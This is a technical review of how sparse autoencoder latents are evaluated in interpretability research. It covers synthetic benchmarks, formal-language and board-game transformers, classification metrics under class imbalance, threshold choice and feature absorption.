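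On real activations, a latent could score poorly because the model doesn't represent the concept. The dense probes rule this out here, because each finds nearly all the firings with a single direction. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned each probe's threshold to maximise its F1, whereas a latent counts as "on" at any value above zero, so some of the difference between 0.88 and 0.974 may come from the threshold rather than the direction.

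The same experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with poor latents. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before picking the next. It reconstructed activations better than any other type, but its GT-MCC and GT-F1 were poor. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved further while both scores fell. The SAE was apparently using chance overlaps between directions to fit the activations. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but relatively poor reconstruction. Without the known features, a researcher comparing the two types by reconstruction error would have chosen the one with worse latents.

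When more latents were active at once (a higher L0), the SAEs detected more of the true firings but also produced more false positives. A latent can therefore look too narrow or too broad for its label because of a training setting, even if the underlying feature hasn't changed.

A dictionary with 4,096 entries can't represent 16,384 features separately, and the training loss rewards latents that blend several features when the dictionary is too small. This weakens any claim that the SAEs failed under ideal conditions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept the limitation but consider it part of the problem to solve, because SAEs for language models are probably also too small.

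### Enough latents, and still no recovery

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) removed that handicap. They scattered 3,200 feature directions at random in 100 dimensions, made each sample a sum of about 20 of them, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least about 0.8 with it. Every feature fired at the same rate in one version, while in the other, rates ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to about 1 in 300,000, which resembles the long tail found in real SAEs.

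| SAE type | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Almost none (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of samples, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. With equal rates, the three types that failed still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. With unequal rates, all four explained about 71%.

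TopK's success with equal rates shows that the samples contained enough information to identify almost every feature, so the other three types failed because of how they search for a solution. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on each sample leaves less room for alternative solutions, which is plausible, but they did not isolate this effect. The number of active features varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK can follow that variation while TopK can't, so TopK's success isn't simply due to a better fit to the data.

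When features fired at unequal rates, the SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent ones. This can still give decent reconstruction because the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%. An SAE can greatly reduce its error by learning the common features, but gains almost nothing from learning one that appears once in 300,000 samples. A claim that a latent represents something common is therefore more likely to be correct than a claim that it represents something rare, even if both have persuasive top examples.

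Two details of the set-up limit how far the result generalizes. The test is severe because, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's closest neighbour typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Reconstruction also explained only 71% of the variance, so an SAE that reconstructed its input much better might have recovered more features. Korznikov and colleagues then compared trained SAEs with frozen ones on real activations, where the true features are unknown.

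### Small transformers trained on formal languages

An artificial activation never has to be useful for anything, whereas a transformer's activations have to support its predictions. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained transformers with two blocks and 128 dimensions on three invented languages. A grammar with fixed probabilities generates each one:

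- Dyck-2 consists of correctly matched brackets of two types.
- Expr consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator in front, as in "plus 3 4".
- English is a small fragment of English with simple subject-verb-object sentences.

More than 99% of the sequences that the trained models generate are grammatical, so the models can clearly do the task. The grammar also supplies an exact label for every token. In Expr, the key quantity is how many more expressions the sequence needs. It starts at 1, an operator with two arguments raises it by 1, an operator with one argument leaves it unchanged, and a digit lowers it by 1:

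| Token | Two-argument operator | One-argument operator | Digit | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions still needed | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Menon and colleagues found a latent that fires when exactly one more expression is needed. In this example, it should fire on the first digit but not the second. Both tokens are digits, so a latent that fires on every digit would fail the test. A researcher can generate as many of these hard negatives as the test requires, without guessing which words in a text might act as cues. In Dyck-2, Menon and colleagues found latents that fire above a certain nesting depth, and others whose value on an opening bracket determines their value on the matching closing bracket. In the English fragment, they found latents that corresponded to the parts of speech.

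Finding these latents depended heavily on how the SAE was trained. To check this, Menon and colleagues replaced the output of the first block with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how often the model still produced valid sequences. They compared an L1 penalty with TopK, and four ways of normalising (rescaling) the SAE's inputs and outputs. The percentages are averages over several SAE sizes and levels of sparsity:

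| Normalisation | Dyck-2: L1 | Dyck-2: TopK | Expr: L1 | Expr: TopK | English: L1 | English: TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 49.3 | 33.3 | 99.9 | 0.3 | 92.5 |
| Input and decoder, with a learned offset | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 69.1 | 1.1 | 50.1 |
| Input only | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 80.8 |
| Input and reconstruction | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All the cells in a language's columns use the same model and layer, so only the SAE can account for the differences between them. The L1-trained SAEs also consistently failed to yield interpretable latents. A researcher who had tried only those would have found no latent for nesting depth and might have concluded that the transformer doesn't track depth. A failed search with one training method is therefore weak evidence about the model or about SAEs in general. Each cell is an average, so a low value may still include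 a few settings that worked.

Menon and colleagues also changed the values of their counter and adjective latents and saw no effect on the text that the models generated.

### Chess and Othello

Board games have more complex rules, and their labels are just as exact. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict the next move in Othello from the list of earlier moves alone. Othello has far too many possible games to memorise, but a short program can compute the board position after any move. The commonly used version of Othello-GPT has eight layers and about 25 million parameters.

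In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on this model and as many on a chess model of the same design. They defined yes-or-no properties of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and scored the SAEs in two ways.

Coverage asks whether the SAE has a single latent for each property. A latent counts as "on" if its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its highest value. For each property $g$ in the set $G$, the score takes the F1 of the best latent, and coverage is the average of these:

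$$\text{Coverage} = \max_t \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(i, t; g)$$

Board reconstruction tests whether the position can be recovered from the latents together. Using 1,000 games, the researchers label each latent with every board property it indicates with at least 95% precision. On 1,000 new games, they predict that a property holds whenever a latent with that label is on, and compute the F1 score of the predicted board.

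As a control, the researchers also trained SAEs on a copy of each model with random weights.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on random-weight model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for random weights show that the SAEs picked up something the models had learned. Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents represent combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Such a latent has high precision for "knight on f3" but low recall, since the knight can be there without the pawn. It helps reconstruct the board, but labeling it "knight on f3" would wrongly imply that it detects every knight on that square. These SAEs hold most of the information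 about the board without having one latent for each piece on each square.

The control is most useful when applied to one property at a time. These F1 scores come from the chess model:

| Property of the player to move | Linear probe, trained model | Best latent, trained model | Best latent, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
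| Still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Attacks two major pieces at once (fork) | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

En passant is a special pawn capture that is legal for only one move, so its label depends on the exact position. The en passant latent's score of 0.90 is strong evidence, because random weights give 0.06. The queen's score of 0.96 provides very little evidence, since players usually lose their queens later in the game and even a random network's activations reflect how far the game has gone. The result for forks is ambiguous because the linear probe reaches only 0.68. The model may not represent forks along a single direction, in which case a weak latent would not indicate a failure of the SAE.

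Surface cues can solve a synthetic task too. Early in a chess game, a token's place in the transcript is enough to guess where most of the pieces stand. Karvonen and colleagues don't score pieces on their starting squares. Under that rule, an SAE on the first layer, where probes find little information about the board, has a reconstruction score of 0.01. The same SAE scores 0.52 if the starting squares are included.

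The scoring also affects the Othello figures. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) reused the same evaluation suite and noticed that it ignores empty squares, so only 128 of the 192 properties in its coverage average can score. Coverage in Othello therefore can't exceed 0.667. If the 2024 figures come from the same calculation, a coverage of 0.52 corresponds to an average F1 of 0.78 on those 128 properties.

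Cao and colleagues also compared eight types of SAE, each with 184 to 260 active latents per position, and found board reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because five of the SAEs were trained on raw activations and three on rescaled ones. Still, the spread agrees with the results on formal languages in showing that the training recipe can determine whether an SAE passes.

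Knowing a game's rules does not show what a model has learned. Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT play 1,000 games, and it made no illegal move in 885 of them. But they also cite earlier work on a version trained on championship games. That version predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. A model can do well by remembering sequences of moves, without having a consistent representation of the board for an SAE to find.

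Features in Othello-GPT are also far denser than those in language models, according to *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), because describing a board takes many of them at once, and more as the game goes on. SAEs rely on few features being active, so a weak result on Othello may partly reflect this mismatch, which would be less of a problem in ordinary text.

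### A language model with known parts

Games and brackets are not language, and artificial activations don't come from a network. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tried to avoid both limitations. They trained a five-layer transformer with 256 dimensions on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. In each layer, a block called the MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active may fire on a token. If $S$ is the set of active neurons, the output of the block is

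$$y = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad |S| = 8, \quad a_i \ge 0$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is a fixed vector that can be read from the model's weights. This is exactly the form that an SAE assumes.

The researchers trained an SAE on the output of the third MLP (numbered layer 2) with 8,192 latents, eight of them active, so a perfect solution was possible. The cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest latent averaged 0.465. Using 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would give about 0.24, so the SAE had learned something about the true vectors but was far from recovering them. Across other sparsity levels and SAE types, the average ranged from 0.365 to 0.469.

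The SAE found a different set of directions that could rebuild the output almost as well as the true ones. Its normalised squared error was only 0.038, so poor reconstruction can't be the main reason, although it might have been in the experiment with 3,200 features.

A transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, did better than the SAE. Its average similarity to the true vectors was 0.709 and its error was 0.01. It still did better when the researchers changed the number of active latents or the type of sparsity so that it no longer had the same form as the MLP. Some of the SAE's difficulty may come from its data. If two neurons always fire together in the same proportion, the output contains only their sum and doesn't show that there were two. Researchers may therefore need more than a layer's outputs to make claims about how it computes.

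These known vectors are units of computation, but not necessarily units of meaning. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 100 random neurons and use each description to predict where the neuron fires. The predictions were 86.6% accurate, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing. Many of the neurons have a clear meaning, such as planning verbs or loud noises, but the accuracy is low enough that some may not. The model containing these neurons is also limited to simple stories, and its designers expect it to lack features for abstract reasoning or world knowledge.

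### What failure and success are worth on each kind of task

| Task | What researchers know | What a failure leaves open | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial activations | Every direction and every firing | Whether real activations are as crowded and as uneven | Whether real features have the assumed form |
| Transformer trained on a rule | The value of each property at every token | Whether the model represents the property, and whether another SAE would find it | Whether the latent follows something correlated, such as the stage of the game |
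| Sparse Transformer | The vectors that each MLP adds up | Whether the outputs alone can identify those vectors | Whether the result holds for larger models and richer text |
| Semantic classification | A human label for each text | Whether the model lacks the concept, spreads it over several latents, or has it where the SAE missed it | Whether the latent follows words, format or meaning |

A method that can find features in a language model should nearly always find them in data that satisfy its assumptions, so a failure there is strong evidence against the method. The Sparse Transformer result is the best example, since the SAE had the right number of latents and the right sparsity, and a perfect solution was available to it. Such a failure lowers the prior odds of every feature claim that rests on that kind of SAE, but it doesn't show that any particular latent in GPT-2 small is mislabeled.

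Success on a synthetic task is much weaker evidence than failure, and sometimes it doesn't carry over to another synthetic dataset. TopK recovered 99.9% of features when all fired equally often but 43% when their frequencies differed, with the same number of features and dimensions. Real text could differ from either dataset in many more ways.

Unlike synthetic tasks, semantic tasks test the representations of a model that somebody wants to understand, so a success is at least evidence about that model. But a good score can come from surface cues, and a bad one can come from a label that fits poorly. Hard negatives and matched pairs help rule out these explanations one at a time, whereas the known features in a synthetic task rule out several at once.

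The main objection to artificial activations is that generating them requires assuming what researchers want to find out. In SynthSAEBench, every feature is a single direction, and each activation is a sum of features. In a real model, some features may be curves or surfaces that no single direction captures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and also that nobody knows how many features, how much correlation or how deep a hierarchy would be realistic. Real networks may also contain phenomena that nobody has thought to include.

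They reply that the benchmark is a lower bound. SAEs are also built on the assumption that features are directions, so data that satisfy it are the favourable case, and an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument applies only to failures, because passing would show that an SAE can handle linear features but not how it would handle others.

Even for failures, the reply holds only if the synthetic data are easier than real activations in every respect that matters, and linearity is only one of these. In the experiment with 100 dimensions, features had a typical nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.36 and could be more crowded than those of a real model. The case for SynthSAEBench is stronger because it reproduces several patterns known from language models: Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well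 but do poorly on probing, and dense probes beat latents. This agreement supports using SynthSAEBench to rank SAE designs, but it is weaker support for the absolute scores, which depend on settings that the designers had to choose.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, not the assumption that features are linear. Their results establish only that SAEs would have a problem even if every feature were a direction. Some real features might not be directions, and an SAE on a language model would then face both problems.

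## Class balance and the choice of metric

On both synthetic and semantic tasks, a latent's score depends on the latent itself, the proportion of examples that carry the concept, and the metric. The same latent can be close to perfect on one metric and, on another, score worse than a classifier that ignores its input.

### A detector that loses to always answering "no"

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 texts are about cooking, a positive rate of 2%, and that someone has named a latent "cooking". It fires on 80% of the cooking texts and on 2% of the others:

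| | Latent fires | Latent stays off |
|---|---|---|
| Text is about cooking | 160 | 40 |
| Text is about something else | 196 | 9,604 |

Used as a yes-or-no classifier, the latent labels 97.6% of the texts correctly. Labeling every text "no" would be correct for 98% of them. That is the constant-answer baseline, the score from giving every example the same label. For accuracy, this baseline is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the positive rate.

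The latent is informative, since a text on which it fires is about 22 times as likely to be about cooking as a random text. Accuracy does not reflect this because, compared with always answering "no", each correct firing adds one right answer and each false alarm removes one. A detector of a rare concept therefore beats that baseline only if more than half of its firings are correct, and here 196 of the 356 are wrong.

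Beating the baseline on accuracy doesn't show that a classifier is good at finding positives, either. Velarde, Weichert and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification*, give the example of a classifier that finds five of 100 positives among 1,000 examples and raises no false alarms. Its accuracy is 90.5%, just above the baseline of 90%, although it misses 95% of the positives.

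### F1, balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation

Three other metrics combine the same four counts in different ways:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

$$\text{Matthews correlation} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The first formula is the earlier F1 rewritten in counts, and it leaves out the true negatives. Balanced accuracy is the accuracy within each class, averaged over the two classes. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two yes-or-no variables, namely whether the text carries the concept and whether the latent fires. The cooking latent has a precision of 0.45, an F1 of 0.58, a balanced accuracy of 0.89 and a Matthews correlation of 0.59.

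To interpret these numbers, one has to know what an uninformed classifier would score. On balanced accuracy it scores 0.5, however often it answers "yes". On the Matthews correlation it scores 0 (a constant answer makes the formula 0/0, which researchers count as 0). F1 has no such fixed value. A classifier that answers "yes" at random on a share $q$ of the texts has precision $p$ and recall $q$, so its F1 is $2pq/(p+q)$. This rises with $q$, and the best uninformed strategy is to answer "yes" every time:

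$$F_1(\text{always yes}) = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A classifier that labels every example positive has an F1 of 0.04 when 2% of examples are positive and 0.67 when the classes are equal. An F1 of 0.60 is therefore respectable for a rare concept but worse than this baseline on a balanced dataset.

F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If the task were to recognise texts that are not about cooking, and an inactive latent meant "yes", F1 would be 0.99. Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation would stay the same.

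### What resampling changes

Probing datasets often contain a far larger share of positives than ordinary text does. Suppose a researcher keeps the 200 cooking texts and draws only 200 of the others at random. The latent still fires on 160 cooking texts, but now on only about four others. Its precision rises to 0.98 and its F1 to 0.88. The same calculation works for any positive rate:

| Positive rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of always "no" | Precision | F1 | F1 of always "yes" | Balanced accuracy | Matthews correlation |
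|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.890 | 0.500 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.944 | 0.800 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 2% | 0.976 | 0.980 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 0.1% | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.89 | 0.17 |

The latent is identical in every row. Its recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ each depend on one class only, so random resampling leaves them alone. Precision depends on both classes, by the same rule that governs the odds on a claim after a test:

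$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

Here $r/f$ is 0.80 / 0.02, or 40. The odds that a firing is correct are therefore 40 to 1 when the classes are equal in size, and 40 to 49 when only 2% of examples are positive.

The precision of 0.45 measures how specific the latent is to cooking in text like the original sample, where most of its firings have nothing to do with cooking. The precision of 0.98 shows only that the latent distinguishes the two classes well when they are equally common, and the balanced accuracy of 0.89 supports much the same claim. The recall of 0.80 supports the claim that the latent detects cooking text at any class balance.

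Equal classes can also make a good latent and a mediocre one look alike. The Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues had a precision of 81% although Arabic made up only 0.13% of tokens, which implies that it fired roughly 3,300 times as often on Arabic tokens as on others. With equal classes, its precision would be above 99.9%, close to the cooking latent's 98%. At a positive rate of 0.13%, a latent that fired 40 times as often on positive tokens as on others would have a precision of 5%.

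In principle, a researcher can measure $r$ and $f$ on equal classes and use the formula to calculate precision at any other positive rate. But a small sample of negatives gives a poor estimate of $f$. Among 200 negatives, a latent with a false positive rate of 0.02 will produce four false alarms on average, but two or six would not be unusual. At a positive rate of 2%, the estimated precision would be 0.62 with two false alarms and 0.35 with six. To support a claim about specificity, a test therefore needs many negatives, even if it has few positives.

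Sampling at the natural rate has the opposite problem when the latent is rare. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random validation sample will probably contain neither. A language model that uses a written description to predict when the latent fires can then get a perfect score by always predicting "does not fire", even if the description mentions Socrates and omits Los Angeles.

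One alternative is to show the language model three texts, with low, medium and high activation, and ask it to rank them by activation, so every question includes a difference to predict. As with any balanced sample, the score doesn't measure how often the description would be right about ordinary text.

Resampling also assumes that the positives at hand are typical. Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance*, make this precise for classifiers in general. If a dataset includes a positive example with features $x$ with probability $\pi_1(x)$ and a negative one with probability $\pi_0(x)$, then

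$$\text{log-odds in the dataset} = \text{true log-odds} + \log\frac{\pi_1(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

In the balanced cooking sample, the researcher kept every positive and one in every 49 negatives. The last term is then $\log 49$ for every text, and subtracting it undoes the resampling. If some kinds of positives are missing, the term varies from text to text and no single correction works. If a dataset's cooking texts all come from recipe websites, it can't be used to show that a latent misses cooking scenes in novels, whatever the class balance, and a held-out set from the same source has the same gap. Hosseininasab and Shugan find on tabular data that results on such test sets can be badly misleading, and they recommend collecting a separate, less biased test set.

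### Names that are too broad or too narrow

A false name is rarely unrelated to the latent. More often it covers too much or too little, and some metrics hardly register one of these errors. Suppose that a latent fires on exactly the 200 cooking texts. Suppose also that 100 of those are about baking and that 400 texts in the sample, including all the cooking texts, are about food:

| Name given to the latent | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Matthews correlation |
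|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooking" (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Baking" (too narrow) | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| "Food" (too broad) | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Half of the latent's firings are not about baking, but balanced accuracy falls by only 0.005 because the 100 false alarms are about 1% of the 9,900 negatives. If the concept were 20 times rarer and half the firings were still wrong, the drop would be 0.00025. F1 and the Matthews correlation penalise both wrong names heavily.

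Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this idea into a test of the metrics themselves. They took units with well-fitting labels from vision and language models in eight settings, then either removed half of the positive labels at random or doubled their number by adding random ones. A reliable metric should fall in both cases. They counted how often each of 18 metrics fell by more than 0.001. These are the results for some of them, with the unit treated as a detector of the concept:

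| Metric | Score falls when labels are halved (too narrow) | Score falls when labels are doubled (too broad) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% of units | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 64% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 94% | 99.8% |
| Pearson correlation with activation | 99% | 99.9% |

The failures came mainly from rare concepts. SAE latents are designed to activate rarely, so they are the units that accuracy and balanced accuracy suit least. This test is easy to pass, however, because a metric's score only has to fall slightly. In a harder comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose function they knew and measured how well each metric ranked the correct label above the wrong ones. Correlation scored 0.88, while F1 and balanced accuracy both scored 0.81. Balanced accuracy can therefore still be useful for choosing among quite different labels, even though it is poor at detecting that a label is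 too narrow.

Even a good metric can mislead if the texts are sampled poorly. To save money, many studies score a description on a mixture of random texts and the texts that activate the latent most strongly. When Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 texts of each kind, correlation detected overly broad labels for only 60% of units. Such a sample includes very few texts that contain the concept but don't activate the latent, and those are the texts that would reveal an overly broad label.

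### ROC AUC and average precision

The metrics so far need a threshold that separates "on" from "off". Two others use the activation as a ranking. ROC AUC is the AUROC met earlier. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the activations of a random positive and a random negative text, and ties count half, then

$$\text{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s^+ = s^-)$$

An uninformed ranking scores 0.5 at any positive rate. For a latent that is merely on or off, AUC equals balanced accuracy. Average precision goes down the ranking from the strongest activation, notes the precision at each positive text, and averages over the $n^+$ positives:

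$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n^+} \sum_{k=1}^{n^+} \frac{k}{\text{rank of the } k\text{th positive}}$$

An uninformed ranking scores about $p$, so average precision, like F1, has a baseline that moves with the class balance.

A latent can have an AUC close to 1 and still have poor precision at every threshold. Suppose the cooking latent activates most strongly on 196 laboratory protocols ("heat gently and stir"), followed by all 200 cooking texts, followed by everything else. Each cooking text ranks above 98% of the negatives, so AUC is 0.98. But a threshold low enough to include any cooking text also includes all 196 protocols. Precision is therefore at most 0.51, which it reaches when the threshold includes every cooking text, and average precision is 0.31. This latent probably responds to written procedures, and nobody who looked at its top examples would have labeled it "cooking".

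Such cases are behind the common advice to prefer average precision when positives are rare. Velarde and colleagues advise against ROC curves for imbalanced data, and *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on detecting rare classes, repeats that AUC can mislead because abundant negatives dominate it. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this advice. They show that the two metrics differ in how they weight false positives. If $t$ is the activation of a random positive text, and $\text{FPR}(t)$ is the share of negatives above it, then

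$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AP} = 1 - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(s > t)}\right]$$

The extra denominator, the share of all texts above the threshold, is small near the top of the ranking, so average precision penalises false positives there much more than those further down. Suppose the positive text ranked second out of 10,000 swaps places with the negative above it. Average precision rises by 0.0025. If the lowest-ranked positive moves from place 1,000 to place 999, average precision rises by about 1/2,500 of that amount. AUC rises by the same tiny amount in both cases.

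McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter, not on class imbalance. They also find that selecting by average precision can favour subgroups with higher positive rates. In a simulation with two groups whose positive rates were 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the ranking with the best average precision favoured the 5% group, and in one version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Choosing by AUC improved the rankings within both groups. On four real tabular datasets, the results matched the predicted bias when the groups' rates differed more, but were mixed when the rates were similar. By analogy, choosing a cooking latent by average precision might favour one that works on recipe websites over one that also works on novels, where cooking is rare.

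Both sides are right about the arithmetic. In the protocol example, the latent does separate cooking from most other texts, as its AUC of 0.98 shows. But people normally name a latent from its strongest activations, and this AUC doesn't support such a name. Average precision fits that claim better, provided that the sample has a realistic positive rate. AUC is more suitable for a claim about the latent's whole range of activation because it doesn't neglect positives with weak activations.

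### Where the threshold goes

Studies turn activations into yes-or-no answers in several ways, and the choice can decide which of two latents looks better. These invented counts are for two candidates on the 10,000 texts:

| | Firing above 0: correct / false alarms | F1 | Firing above 2: correct / false alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 160 / 196 | 0.58 | 140 / 20 | 0.78 |
| Latent B | 120 / 30 | 0.69 | 90 / 10 | 0.60 |

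Latent B scores higher than latent A if any activation above zero counts as firing. If each latent is scored at its better threshold, A scores higher, at 0.78 to B's 0.69. Most of A's false positives are weak activations, which a higher threshold removes.

A threshold of zero suits claims about the SAE as it operates, because the decoder adds a latent's direction whenever its activation is positive. GT-F1 in SynthSAEBench follows this rule. A tuned threshold suits the claim that the activation contains enough information to detect the concept. Researchers have to tune it on separate data, or the score will be too high, and they have to do so for every method they compare. In its comparison, SynthSAEBench tuned the threshold only for the dense probes.

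A one-latent logistic probe predicts "yes" when $b + wz > 0$, so for a positive weight $w$ its learned threshold is $-b/w$. By the log-odds formula above, a probe trained on equal classes has a $b$ that is too high by about $\log 49$, or 3.9, for text with 2% positives. Its threshold is therefore too low by $3.9/w$, and it will produce many false positives on ordinary text. A probe trained at 2% may instead predict "no" for almost everything, which gives high accuracy but low recall, even when the latent ranks the texts well.

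*VAE-Inf* labels the highest-scoring examples as positive, up to the share that are actually positive, for instance the top 0.17% in a dataset of credit card fraud. On the cooking texts, this would mean the 200 strongest activations. False positives and false negatives are then equal in number, so precision, recall and F1 are equal too. The rule makes comparisons fair, but it can't show whether a latent's name is too broad or too narrow, because it removes the gap between precision and recall that would indicate this.

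Any threshold discards information about how strongly a unit activates. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that this is why metrics that use the full activation did somewhat better in their comparison, since no single threshold suited every unit. For each of 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang compared a correct description with one that reversed the high and medium activations but kept the same on-off pattern. Their ranking test scored the correct description higher in all 80 cases, while scoring based only on whether the feature fired did so in at most 22.

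### Feature absorption

An SAE can also leave a latent at exactly zero on texts that clearly carry its concept, and then no positive threshold will recover them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trace many such gaps to a conflict between sparsity and hierarchies of features. Every token "short" starts with S, so a feature for "short" never appears without the feature for "starts with S". Suppose that the two have directions $f_S$ and $f_{short}$ of length 1 at right angles. The activation on "short" is then $f_S + f_{short}$, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

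- It can switch on one latent for each feature, with an activation of 1 each. This costs 2 under an L1 penalty.
- It can switch on a single latent that points along $f_S + f_{short}$. That vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the cost is 1.41.

Both give a perfect reconstruction, so training favours the single latent. The general latent does not activate on "short", and the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

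Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, active on 5% of samples, fire only when another, active on 25%, also fired. The latent for the more common feature still had the correct decoder direction, but it stayed off whenever the rarer feature was on. It therefore missed a fifth of the common feature's occurrences, for a recall of 0.80 with perfect precision. A correct decoder direction is thus not enough to show that a latent detects the feature.

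The search for absorption in real models used the task of identifying a word's first letter, where the labels leave little room for dispute. Most of the work was on Gemma-2-2B and the public Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

1. Give the model a prompt that spells out the first letter of a few words, then a new word, and record the activations at that word.
2. Train a dense probe for each letter.
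3. For each letter, find the latent whose encoder direction is most similar to the probe.
4. Measure the latent's precision and recall on words that were not in the probe's training set.

In layer 3 of one SAE, latent 6510 has an F1 of 0.81 for "starts with S". It fires on most such words but not on "short", although the probe for S classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and its variants, fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it is about five times as active on "short", so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

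Removing latent 1085 on "short" strongly reduced the model's preference for the letter S over other letters. Removing the latent had little effect once Chanin and colleagues had taken the probe's direction out of it. So the missing information about the letter was in latent 1085, and the model used it.

Precision and top activating examples can't reveal this problem, since every word on which latent 6510 fires may well start with S. A recall test on a handful of words would probably miss it too, unless they included "short". A 20-latent probe can also hide the gap if latent 1085 is one of the 20.

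Low recall has other possible causes, so Chanin and colleagues defined a stricter measure. Some features split in a way that people can easily understand. In one SAE, for example, one latent fires on words with a lowercase "l" and another on words with a capital "L". They add latents to a k-sparse probe as long as each raises F1 by more than 0.03, and treat the resulting group as the detector. Among words that the dense probe gets right but the whole group misses, they count an absorption when a single other latent dominates the effect on the model's answer and points at least slightly along the probe's direction:

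$$\text{Absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{true positives of the dense probe}}$$

The denominator of the absorption rate excludes words whose first letter the probe can't detect in the activations, so a weakness of the model doesn't count against the SAE. The rate probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires only weakly. The metric also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the information has already moved to a later token. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including those they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

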